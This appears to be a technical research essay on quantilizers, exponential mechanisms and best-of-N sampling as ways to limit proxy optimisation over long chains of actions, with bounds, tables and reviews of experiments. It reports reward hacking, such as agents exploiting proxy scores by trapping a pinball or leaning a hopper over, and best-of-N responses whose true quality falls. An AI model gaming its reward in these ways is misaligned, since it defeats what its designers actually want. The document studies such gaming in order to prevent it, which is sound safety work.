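Without ties at the threshold, every chain of n actions from a quantilizer has a total log-ratio of exactly n ln(1/q), so there is no variation to average out.

The bounded-range theorems do not apply to the quantilizer because it rejects some actions. If those actions are ignored, the log-ratios of the rest lie in an interval of length β = 0, but the KL divergence can still exceed β²/8. The proof of that bound requires the base probabilities of all the actions the mechanism can take to add up to 1. For a quantilizer they add up to q, so the same argument gives a bound of ln(1/q) instead of zero, and the quantilizer's divergence equals that bound at every choice.

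The exact slack follows from a formula in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*. If Z is the total log-ratio, then a limit of ε on the total needs a slack equal to the average of max(0, 1 − exp(ε − Z)). For a quantilizer Z is constant, so the slack is

1 − exp(ε)q^n

as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose n ln(1/q) is 100. A slack of one in a million lowers the limit to 99.999999, and even a slack of one half lowers it only to 99.3. Lowering it to 20 would require a slack of 1 − exp(−80), which is so close to 1 that the limit would guarantee practically nothing.

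Ties weaken this result slightly. With q = 0.2, the trading agent's log-ratio is 0 on the 45% of its choices that tie at the threshold and 1.61 on the rest. The maximum total over a year is again 402, but the total exceeds 280 only about once in a million years. This reduction comes entirely from the tied actions and would disappear with finely graded scores.

### Ten thousand choices

Suppose the base distribution spreads scores evenly from 0 to 1, and an agent makes 10,000 choices. A quantilizer with ln(1/q) = 0.01 discards the worst 1% of the base distribution at each choice. It gains about 0.005 per choice over the base distribution, or 49.75 in total. Every sequence it produces is exp(100) times as likely as under the base distribution.

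An exponential mechanism with β = 0.0597 has the same average gain. Its bound is

10,000 × 0.0597²/8 + 0.0597 × √(10,000 × 13.8/2) = 4.5 + 15.7 ≈ 20.1,

where 13.8 is the logarithm of a million. Outside a slack of one in a million, its sequences are therefore at most about exp(20) times as likely as under the base. The theorem allows for any distribution of scores, so even this is cautious. For evenly spread scores, the total log-ratio averages only 1.5 and exceeds 9.7 about once in a million runs.

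The advantage grows with the length of the chain. Suppose designers want the total factor to stay below 100, and accept a slack of one in a million for the exponential mechanism. The total gains in score over the base are then:

| Number of choices | Quantilizer | Exponential mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 13.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.30 | 136 |

The exponential mechanism's total gain overtakes the quantilizer's at about 290 choices. It then keeps growing with √n, while the quantilizer's has almost reached its upper limit.

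The quantilizer reaches the factor of exp(100) when none of 10,000 choices is an action from the worst 1%, so the factor does not mean that the quantilizer is more dangerous in every respect. This event has probability exp(−100) under the base distribution, exp(−97) under the exponential mechanism and 1 under the quantilizer. A harm that occurs only in this event would be exp(100) times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution.

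For many other harms, the exponential mechanism and the quantilizer would differ very little. Suppose a hidden harm occurs when the total score exceeds 5,150, perhaps because such large profits drain the market of cash. This happens about once in 10 million runs under the base distribution, once in 3,900 with the exponential mechanism, and once in 4,400 with the quantilizer. The composition theorem covers both kinds of harm with one guarantee. The quantilizer's guarantee must be weak enough to cover the first kind, even if the designers care only about the second.

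### What can happen inside the slack

The main objection to the saving is that it limits probabilities but not expected harm. Under the theorem, the agent's probability of any event is at most δ plus exp(x) times the base's probability, where x is the limit on the total log-ratio. A chooser could copy the base except in one run in a million, when it does something the base never does. It would satisfy this kind of guarantee with x = 0 and δ = one in a million. If the hidden harm from that act is unlimited, the chooser's expected harm is unlimited too.

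An exponential mechanism never takes an action that has zero probability under the base, so its worst-case ratio over a chain is finite. In the 10,000-choice example, this ratio is exp(297), for a sequence in which every action has the highest score, while the quantilizer's worst-case ratio is exp(100). If the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative, the quantilizer has the better guarantee at the same average gain. No composition theorem can change this, because the converse for single choices also applies to whole sequences, so a rule that makes some sequence exp(297) times as likely as it is under the base can multiply some hidden cost by exp(297).

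The exponential mechanism exceeds the quantilizer's factor only on sequences with an average score above 0.67, which the base produces with probability below 10^(−780). The harm from these sequences would have to exceed 10^780 units to add even 1 to the base's expected cost.

An obvious reply is that real costs have a ceiling. Let C be the most that a whole chain can cost. Applying the bound on events to every level of cost from 0 to C, and adding up, gives

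agent's expected cost ≤ exp(x) × base's expected cost + δC.

The ceiling C can be a high guess, because reducing the slack δ raises the exponent x only slightly. If C were a million times higher, designers could reduce δ from one in a million to one in a trillion, and x would rise from 20.1 to 26.6.

Suppose the only hidden cost is a catastrophe that either happens or does not, and the base causes it once in a trillion runs. The exponential mechanism then causes it at most about once in 1,800 runs. The same information gives no bound for the quantilizer, because the catastrophe could happen whenever a run contains no action from the worst 1%. The exponential mechanism therefore regains its advantage in expected harm when harm is capped.

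Designers can also do without a ceiling if they know the average squared cost under the base. The moment inequality with λ = 1 limits the chain's Rényi divergence of order 2, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

agent's expected cost ≤ exp(nβ²/8) × √(base's average squared cost).

This bound is tight, and in the example the factor is only 86, compared with exp(50) for the quantilizer. For the one-in-a-trillion catastrophe, the exponential mechanism's limit improves to about once in 11,600 runs.

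Both replies require knowledge that designers may not have. For an agent that trades once a day, 10,000 choices take 40 years, so no record of human traders could show that they cause a catastrophe only once in a trillion such runs. A ceiling on cost is easier to justify for the loss of a fund's own capital, for example, than for damage to the whole financial system. If the base causes the catastrophe once in a million runs, the bound with the ceiling exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, while the bound from the squared cost still allows a probability as high as 8.6%.

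### Softening the quantilizer

A quantilizer can benefit from the composition theorem if it keeps some weight on low-scoring actions. The exponential mechanism applied to a pass mark is a softened quantilizer of this kind. It has one log-ratio for actions that pass and another for the rest, and the two differ by β, so its range is bounded and the theorem applies. This softened quantilizer has the same form as the worst-case mechanism that Dong and colleagues use, so no bounded-range rule with the same β needs a weaker guarantee. But it may need a smaller β than the ordinary exponential mechanism to reach the same score.

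One way to soften a quantilizer is to toss a biased coin before each choice and either quantilize or copy the base, depending on the result. The calculations below use evenly spread scores and 10,000 choices, with the settings adjusted so that every rule has the same total gain of 49.75.

| Rule | Total log-ratio exceeded once in a million runs | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Always discard the worst 1% | 100, on every run | 100 |
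| Discard the worst 2% on half of choices | 62 | 101 |
| Discard the worst half on 2% of choices | 11.4 | 197 |
| Exponential mechanism, β = 0.0597 | 9.7 | 297 |

Discarding the worst half on 2% of choices makes each low-scoring action only 2% less likely than under the base. This method has a β of 0.0398, and the theorem limits its total log-ratio to 12.4, compared with 20.1 for the ordinary exponential mechanism. But its actual one-in-a-million total is slightly higher than the exponential mechanism's, because the theorem's bound depends only on the length of the interval, and the exponential mechanism's log-ratios are mostly near the middle of their interval.

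Discarding the worst 2% of actions on half of the choices is a much smaller improvement. The agent takes one of these actions on only about 100 of the 10,000 choices, so there are few negative log-ratios to offset the positive ones. Its β is 0.70, for which the theorem gives a limit far above the largest possible total of 101. For the theorem to give a useful limit, the rule must take low-scoring actions often, not just occasionally, and favour high-scoring ones only slightly.

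The choices to quantilize must also be picked at random. Suppose the designers pick 199 of the 10,000 choices in advance and quantilize each with q = 0.5. The total gain is again 49.75, but every sequence that can occur is now 2^199, or about exp(138), times as likely as under the base. The harmful event could be a run in which all 199 of those choices come from the top half. A fresh coin toss for each choice avoids this problem because no fixed list of choices is certain to be quantilized.

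Softening the rule lowers the one-in-a-million total from 100 to 9.7, but raises the largest possible total, shown in the last column of the table, from 100 to 297. A designer who wants protection against hidden costs of any size should keep the strict quantilizer, despite its factor of exp(100). If the designer can put an upper bound on the cost, or estimate its average square under the base, the exponential mechanism or a quantilizer that mostly copies the base gives a far stronger guarantee.

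## Choosing whole sequences at once

Softening each choice separately lowers the probability ratio of a typical sequence of actions but leaves a few sequences with a very large ratio. An agent can avoid this by ranking complete sequences and quantilizing once. The worst-case ratio for a sequence is then 1/q, regardless of its length.

Both single-choice results also hold for whole sequences. The average of any nonnegative hidden cost is at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution, even if the cost depends on a pattern across every choice. Among all rules that make no sequence more than K times as likely as the base distribution does, the whole-sequence quantilizer with q = 1/K has the highest average total score.

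For the trading agent, take a week of five independent mornings and rank weeks by total score:

| Rule | Largest factor for a week | Average weekly score | Weeks with borrowing every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders | 1 | 1.55 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilize each day, q = 0.2 | 3,125 | 3.25 | 1 in 32 |
| Quantilize each day, q = 0.725 | 5 | 2.14 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Quantilize the week, q = 0.2 | 5 | 2.45 | 1 in 20,000 |

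With the same limit of 5, an agent that ranks whole weeks earns about 15% more than one that ranks each day's actions. The weekly agent can keep cash on one morning if the other four make up for it, whereas the daily quantilizer uses part of its factor every morning to avoid keeping cash.

The agent doesn't have to draw the whole sequence on Monday. It can choose one action at a time if it knows, after each possible action, how likely the base is to finish in the top fraction. An action that raises this chance from 1% to 1.5% becomes 1.5 times as likely, and one that lowers it from 1.5% to 0.9% becomes 0.6 times as likely. The chance starts at q and ends at 1, so the factors along any completed sequence multiply to exactly 1/q. (Ties at the threshold need the same adjustment as for a single choice.)

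### How much each rule gains

Suppose that every choice has evenly spread scores from 0 to 1, the choices are independent, and the designers accept a total factor of K = 100. The figures below are total gains over the base distribution:

| Number of choices | Quantilize each choice | Exponential mechanism, slack 0.01 | Quantilize the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 43 | 77 |
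| 1,000,000 | 2.30 | 432 | 769 |

The middle column has a weaker guarantee than the other two because one run in 100 may exceed the factor of 100. Over 10,000 choices, the largest possible factor is about exp(258). The objection about unlimited harm within this 1-in-100 slack applies only to the middle column.

A single score has a variance of 1/12, so the total of n scores has a standard deviation of √(n/12), which is 2.89 for 100 choices. The total is close to normally distributed, and the top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The whole-sequence quantilizer's gain is therefore 2.67 × 2.89 = 7.7.

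The exponential mechanism with a small strength β raises the average total by about βn/12. Write this gain as s standard deviations, so that s = β√(n/12). The total log-ratio is then roughly normal, with mean s²/2 and standard deviation s. One run in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the designers need

s²/2 + 2.33s = ln 100.

This gives s = 1.50 and a gain of 1.50 × 2.89 = 4.3. The earlier table for the exponential mechanism shows smaller gains because it used a slack of one in a million and a theorem that covers every distribution of scores. With that slack, the normal calculation gives a gain of 2.6 for 100 choices and 26 for 10,000.

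In both cases the gain is a fixed number of standard deviations, so it grows with √n, while the per-choice quantilizer's gain levels off at (ln K)/2. Over 100 choices, both quantilizers select from a set of sequences that holds 1% of the base's probability. The per-choice quantilizer's set contains the sequences with no action from the worst 4.5%, and most of these have ordinary totals. To match the whole-sequence gain of 7.7, the per-choice quantilizer would need a total factor of about 18 million.

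The difference is even larger when opportunities are rare. In the earlier chain of 100 choices, where one action in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0, the per-choice quantilizer averages 0.199 successes even if it applies its whole factor of 100 to one choice. The whole-sequence quantilizer averages 1.48, because it doesn't have to decide beforehand which choice will succeed.

If the hidden harm is the sum of harms from separate choices, the per-choice quantilizer has the better guarantee. At a gain of 7.7 over 100 evenly spread choices, it makes a particular action at a particular step at most 1.18 times as likely as under the base, while a whole-sequence quantilizer with the same gain can make it up to 1.52 times as likely. Ranking whole sequences is the better rule for designers who cannot rule out harm from combinations of choices.

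### Each choice looks like an exponential mechanism

Over a long chain, a whole-sequence quantilizer's individual choices look almost exactly as if it reweighted each action by an exponential of its score, although it never does. This follows from the Gibbs conditioning principle in probability theory. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) traces the principle's history to work in the 1920s on how a fixed total energy divides among many particles.

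Their simplest theorem concerns independent draws from the numbers 1 to m, all equally likely. Suppose a series of draws averaged α. As the series gets longer, the distribution of the first draw, given that average, approaches one in which the number x has probability proportional to exp(λx), with λ set so that the mean is α. A fair die, for example, averages 3.5. Among very long series of rolls that happen to average 4.5, the first roll is a six about 35% of the time and a one about 5% of the time, and each number is 1.45 times as likely as the number below it.

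The proof starts with the case where α equals the true mean. The report then carries almost no information about the first draw, so the draw's distribution hardly changes. For any other α, Van Campenhout and Cover replace the original distribution with the exponentially reweighted one whose mean is α. The reweighting multiplies the probability of every series with the same total by the same factor, so the probabilities given the total stay the same. Since α is the mean of the new distribution, the argument from the first case applies.

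A quantilizer sets a minimum for the total instead of an exact value. Van Campenhout and Cover also present a theorem that Oscar Lanford proved in 1973 for averages within an interval. If the interval lies above the mean, the distribution of the first draw approaches the exponential reweighting whose mean is the interval's lower end, because nearly all long series whose averages reach the interval only just reach it. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) states the principle for an average above a threshold. According to *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022), the KL divergence between the conditional distribution of the first draw and its limit also shrinks to zero.

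The whole-sequence quantilizer and the exponential mechanism already match closely at q = 0.01 for 100 choices whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution. At any given step, the quantilizer makes an action with a score near 1 about 1.52 times as likely as under the base distribution, and an action with a score near 0 about 0.60 times as likely. For an exponential mechanism with the same average score (β = 0.94), the factors are 1.54 and 0.60.

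But the two rules combine these choices differently. The exponential mechanism makes each choice independently, so about 35% of its runs exceed the factor of 100, and the largest possible factor is around 6 × 10^18. The whole-sequence quantilizer excludes every run whose total falls below the threshold and gives all the others the same factor. Its choices are slightly dependent, since a run with a poor start needs better actions later to reach the threshold.

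*Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) credits the mathematician Imre Csiszár with extending the principle to several draws at once. In the limit of a long series, any fixed number of draws are independent, each with the same exponential reweighting. So if the two rules have the same average score, a harm that depends on five particular choices in a very long series is about equally likely under both. The principle does not cover harms that depend on the whole series, such as those caused by an unusual total.

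These theorems keep the threshold for the average score fixed above the mean as the chain grows, so the top fraction shrinks exponentially. With evenly spread scores, a threshold of 0.58 for the average over 1,000 choices corresponds to a factor K of roughly exp(41). If K stays at 100, the threshold moves towards the mean as the chain grows, and the matching β falls as 1/√n, from 0.94 for 100 choices to 0.092 for 10,000.

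Van Campenhout and Cover also note that the theorem fails when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, because no exponential reweighting then has the required mean. This cannot happen with proxy scores between 0 and 1.

### The same result for language models

Researchers who align language models have studied a similar result, comparing best-of-N sampling over complete responses with reinforcement learning under a KL limit, whose ideal solution is an exponential mechanism over complete responses. Best-of-N behaves much like a whole-sequence quantilizer with q = 1/N and has the same limit on its worst-case ratio. With 100 evenly spread choices per sequence, best-of-100 gains about 7.2, compared with 7.7 for the quantilizer.

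Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N sampling and KL-constrained optimization converge for a very simple language model. The model draws each token (a word fragment) independently from one fixed distribution, and the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each token. If a response has m tokens, the number of samples is N = exp(mδ), and the KL limit is mδ, then the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

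One step in the proof is useful beyond this simple model. If a method stays within the KL limit and its average reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from the exponential mechanism is at most βε. So a method that is nearly optimal in reward and KL divergence must produce a distribution of responses similar to the exponential mechanism's. Yang and colleagues then show that best-of-N reaches nearly the same reward per token.

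They also give a small example of how the methods differ. A response has two tokens, and the best token has a base probability of 0.2. Best-of-2 selects it 33% of the time in each position. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time. Under the exponential mechanism, the two positions are independent.

Yang and colleagues' convergence result applies to the divergence divided by the length m, so the total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than m. The two methods' worst cases can also differ greatly. With evenly spread scores, β = 1 and 1,000 choices, the largest factor is about exp(41) for the matching best-of-N method and about exp(459) for the exponential mechanism. Yang and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that the two methods also give similar probabilities to unusual runs. Designers who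 worry about rare hidden harms therefore can't treat the two as interchangeable.

Real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend only on two successive contexts. With N = exp(mδ), the divergence per token again goes to zero.

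Their analysis also shows how an exponential mechanism over whole sequences makes each choice. It multiplies an action's base probability by exp(β × immediate reward) and by the base's average of exp(β × all later reward) after that action. Far from the end of a long sequence, these probabilities converge to a fixed rule.

When earlier choices affect later ones, the second factor can reverse which action the mechanism favors. Suppose the base is equally likely to take action A or action B. A gives a reward of 0 today and 1 tomorrow, while B gives 0.5 today and 0 tomorrow. With β = ln 16, an exponential mechanism that scores actions only by today's reward gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 4, so it takes A 20% of the time. If it scores the whole sequence instead, A has a weight of 16 and B still has 4, so it takes A 80% of the time. The two versions agree only when choices don't influence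 each other, as in the model that Yang and colleagues studied.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find that, for a single choice with continuous rewards, best-of-n and the exponential mechanism agree exactly only if the reward's distance below its maximum follows an exponential distribution. Such a reward has no lower limit, so scores between 0 and 1 never give an exact match. But the methods can still be very close. For d equally likely options with rewards of the corresponding shape, the KL divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 for best-of-10 with 100 options. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check with random distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 options, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000.

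### What whole-sequence choice requires

A LessWrong commenter summarized the case against limiting each action separately by noting that chaining together 100 actions at the 99th percentile is not the same as picking a 99th-percentile policy. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 100 actions at the 99th percentile total 99, while a 99th-percentile sequence totals only about 56.7. A sequence drawn from the base distribution has a probability of about 10^(−158) of totaling 99 or more, so an agent that always takes 99th-percentile actions soon ends up in situations that no human trader has ever produced.

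The same commenter doubted that whole-policy limits would help with the most ambitious tasks. Choosing near the 99th percentile is fine for stacking blocks, but an AI that cures cancer must do something very unlikely under the distribution of human behaviour. Designers can't require that while restricting the AI to likely behaviour. The commenter thought that moderation in each action might still have some benefit, though nobody yet understands what it would be.

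This objection is correct for any strict limit on the sequence ratio. By the earlier bound on success probabilities, a quantilizer with K = 100 can be reliable only if the base already succeeds about once in 100 attempts. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about filtering the outputs of AI models, similarly argues that the method has a safety advantage only when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a more important problem than the statistical drawbacks of filtering. That seems right for long chains as well, since if the base causes a disaster in one run out of 200, a factor of 100 allows disasters in up to half of all runs.

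Choosing whole sequences also takes more computation. The simplest method is to simulate complete runs from the base, estimate the threshold for the top fraction, and then keep simulating until a run passes. This takes about K runs for each one the agent carries out, so with K = 100, a chain of 10,000 choices requires about a million simulated choices. Raising K further adds little gain for the extra computation. Over 10,000 evenly spread choices, the gain is 77 for K = 100, 114 for K = 10,000 and 143 for K = 1,000,000. Designers could reduce the computation needed during use by training a second model on the runs that pass, but they would then need a separate guarantee covering that model's errors.

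### Planning for observations

The calculations so far assume that the agent can rank sequences of actions before it starts. But a trader has to react to prices it doesn't control, so the agent must instead rank policies, which specify what to do after every possible history. It scores each policy by its expected total and quantilizes once. The 1/q bound still holds, because a policy's hidden cost is its average cost over the possible market outcomes.

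How much the agent gains depends on how the designers turn observed behaviour into a distribution over policies. Suppose someone tosses a coin between choices, and the result affects no score. One base distribution picks a number for each day in advance and ignores the coin. Another picks a fresh number for every possible series of tosses. Both produce the same observable behaviour, but with 100 choices and q = 0.01, quantilizing policies gains 7.7 from the first base and about 1 from the second. In the second case, a policy's expected score on day 10, for example, is an average over 512 possible histories, so nearly all policies have about the same expected total. Designers can't tell from records of human behaviour which base is right, because the records never include what the same person would have done after a different toss.

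Choosing one action at a time does not avoid the problem. An agent could multiply the probability of each action by the factor by which that action changes the chance of a top-1% year. But prices also change that chance. If a price fall halves the chance and the agent still finishes in the top 1%, the factors for its own actions multiply to 200 instead of 100. To keep a strict limit on this product, the agent has to allow for such bad luck in advance.

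The agent must also keep to the plan it has chosen, because replanning partway through brings back the multiplication that choosing whole sequences was supposed to remove. Suppose it faces two choices with evenly spread scores and draws a plan from the top 1% of pairs of actions. If it carries out the whole plan, no pair is more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it instead takes the first action and then quantilizes the second choice afresh with q = 0.01, some pairs become about 1,414 times as likely.

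A compromise is to divide a long chain into blocks and quantilize each block once. The factors for the blocks multiply, so each must be smaller. For 10,000 evenly spread choices with a total factor of 100, the gains are:

| Blocks | Choices in each block | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.3 |

Planning 100 choices ahead instead of 10,000 gives up a little over 60% of the gain but still earns 12 times as much as quantilizing each choice separately. The shorter horizon makes simulation easier, because the agent only has to predict the market to the end of the current block.

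An agent that chooses actions in short blocks has to score an unfinished task. One proposal in forum discussions is to rank short plans by how likely the user, looking at the situation at the end of each plan, would think the whole task is to succeed. In chess, the AI would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach. By repeating this, it could play much better than the user, though not as well as an engine that simply tries to win.

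A critic replied that chess engines are so much stronger than people that many of the moves both rate highly would be ones people misjudge. The AI would then keep to human-like moves while steering the game somewhere the user did not foresee. The proposal's defender answered that the AI aims only for the user's estimate at the end of each short plan, not for a distant goal of its own. The critic accepted this but noted that the proposal then relies heavily on those estimates. If the user consistently overrates some kind of position, the AI will favour it in every block, and the factors for the blocks still multiply.

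## What controlled experiments show

No published experiment seems to have measured how fast a quantilizer's worst-case ratio grows over a chain of choices. Two studies have tested quantilizers themselves, and in both the quantilizer selects only once. Newer studies test best-of-n and soft best-of-n sampling, which approximate the quantilizer and the exponential mechanism respectively, and some repeat the selection at every step of a task.

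### A quantilizer that chooses once

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested a quantilizer on a simulated board of 25 tiles. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put. Most tiles give a reward of 0.1 per step, while one, two or four goal tiles give 0.9. One corrupt tile displays a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. The agent sees only the displayed rewards.

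The quantilizer walks at random until it has visited every tile. It then picks uniformly at random among the tiles whose displayed reward meets a threshold, goes to the one it picked and stays there. This is a single choice, even though each run lasts a million steps, and its base distribution is uniform over the tiles. When there is one goal tile, only that tile and the corrupt one meet the threshold, so q is 2/25. The corrupt tile's probability should therefore rise from 4% to 50%, the most the 1/q bound allows, and the length of the stay does not raise it further.

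Everitt and colleagues compared this agent with two that choose a new action at every step, using learned estimates of future reward. One takes the action with the highest estimate but acts at random 10% of the time, and the other uses softmax selection. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column follows from the definition of a quantilizer, if the quantilizer picks evenly among the tiles that pass.

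| Goal tiles | Best-looking action | Softmax | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Expected for quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did better than both other agents in every row, usually by a wide margin. Its results are close to the expected values with two or four goal tiles but not with one, where the difference between thresholds is also puzzling. No tile displays a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds admit the same tiles, and chance alone could hardly produce 0.049 when the expected value is 0.45. The runs must have departed from the definition in some way.

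The comparison with softmax also changes both the selection rule and the base distribution. Everitt and colleagues explain softmax's failure with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. Softmax chooses among actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while their quantilizer chooses among states and picks each half the time. But if 99 out of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, a quantilizer over actions would also end up there 99% of the time, and softmax over states would do so only about half the time. The example therefore shows that the base distribution matters, but it provides little evidence about which rule is better.

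The same problem affects quantilizers that choose among whole policies. If many policies collect their reward from one corrupt state, an agent that samples from the best policies will mostly pick different routes to that state. Everitt and colleagues propose sampling among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They say this version is impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy.

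### Imitating the best demonstrations

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three video games and simulated control tasks, using recorded human attempts as the base distribution. Carey ranked complete attempts by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. Selection therefore applied to whole sequences of actions, though the network acted one step at a time.

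| Task | Human attempts | Proxy score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Distance covered and time upright |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Agents trained to maximize the proxy score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true performance than these agents in every task. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, however, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the human attempts. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q brought no substantial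 improvement.

This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines. It also doesn't match the theory. The quantilizer did best in Hopper, but of the three tasks, it has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there can only be harmful.

Carey points to two sources of error. The quantilizer has only a sample from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the attempts it imitates. With q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. The Hopper agent also departs from the definition of a quantilizer. Human players could only push each joint forward, push it back or leave it alone, but the trained agent applied the average of the predicted pushes. A push of 0.3, for example, has a base probability of zero, so the 1/q bound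 does not cover it.

### Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-n sampling is much easier to run on a language model than a quantilizer, because it needs only n drafts and a score for each. But best-of-8 returns a draft from outside the top eighth 34% of the time, which a quantilizer with q = 1/8 never does. Within the top eighth, best-of-8 also shifts probability towards the highest-scoring drafts, while the quantilizer keeps the base model's proportions.

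When a very rare exploit has the top score and q = 1/n, both rules make it about n times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Soft best-of-n also draws n drafts, but picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the exponential mechanism from this rule is at most sinh(β/2)²/n. With β = ln 16 and 100 drafts, this bound is 0.035. With β = 8, a bound of 0.01 requires about 74,500 drafts. Like best-of-n, soft best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as under the base, a limit the exponential mechanism lacks.

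*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of sampling on complete responses. In one experiment, the base model was Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, which wrote 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. Another Pythia model supplied the proxy score. The experimenters set the true reward equal to the proxy score for most responses but reversed the relationship for the highest-scoring ones, so that those responses were worse than their scores indicated.

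The true reward from best-of-n eventually fell as n grew. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. This is expected, because best-of-50 picks a response from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the true reward. Much smaller models learned proxy rewards from its preferences, in some cases with 25% label noise. Where the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, soft best-of-n with a suitable β reached the peak value and avoided the decline. Where the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best β was 0, which leaves the base distribution unchanged.

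*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as best-of-N considers more answers. With a more pessimistic way of scoring the answers, accuracy keeps improving as N grows.

Whether best-of-N is optimal can depend on the measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is optimal up to constant factors for win rate, which is how often its response beats a competitor's. It is not optimal for expected reward. Win rate is a poor guide to rare, severe harms because a disastrous response counts as a single loss.

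### Repeating the selection at every step

In all the language-model experiments above, the rule selects once per prompt. Robot experiments are closer to repeated choice because the robot selects many times during a task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects and must avoid, for example, touching obstacles or simulated human hands.

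The base policy was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each selection, the model generated N short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted the effect of each. The robot carried out the sequence with the best combined score for progress and safety, then selected again five control steps later. An episode lasted at most 200 control steps, so it contained up to 40 selections.

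The experimenters built errors into the predictions and judged the outcomes in an unaltered simulator. They either added noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Each setting covered 600 episodes. The soft best-of-75 rows use the β values that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each error.

| Selection rule | Error in predictions | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
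|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best-of-75 | None | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best-of-75 | Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best-of-75 | Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best-of-75 | Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Soft best-of-75 | Noisy positions | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Soft best-of-75 | Arm too weak | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Soft best-of-75 | Arm too strong | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Forty selections among 75 candidates can make a sequence of movements up to 75^40, or about 10^75, times as likely as under the base policy. Yet selection with a flawed scorer made the robot slightly safer on average than the base policy. The scorer's prediction errors removed most of the possible safety benefit without causing a net increase in violations, so the multiplied bound is a very poor forecast of the result.

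Some groups of tasks did get worse as the number of candidates, N, increased. In the hardest tasks involving human hands, when the predictions overstated how strongly the arm responded, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as N rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, but the pattern remained when they increased the number of runs per task from 10 to 18.

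They also counted unsafe movements that the scorer had predicted to be safe. For noisy positions, they tested a rule that rejects every movement with a predicted violation, using the same saved situations but varying the number of candidates, N. Raising N from 5 to 75 increased unsafe choices from 95 to 161. Part of this rise may come from 268 situations that the N = 5 count leaves out because none of the five candidates looked safe. With the other two errors, the counts rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Episodes with at least two such mistakes also became more common.

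These increases were between 1.7-fold and 2.9-fold, while the limit on the ratio for a single selection rose 15-fold. A safety filter based on the scorer's predictions cannot remove these mistakes, because the scorer predicts that all of these movements are safe.

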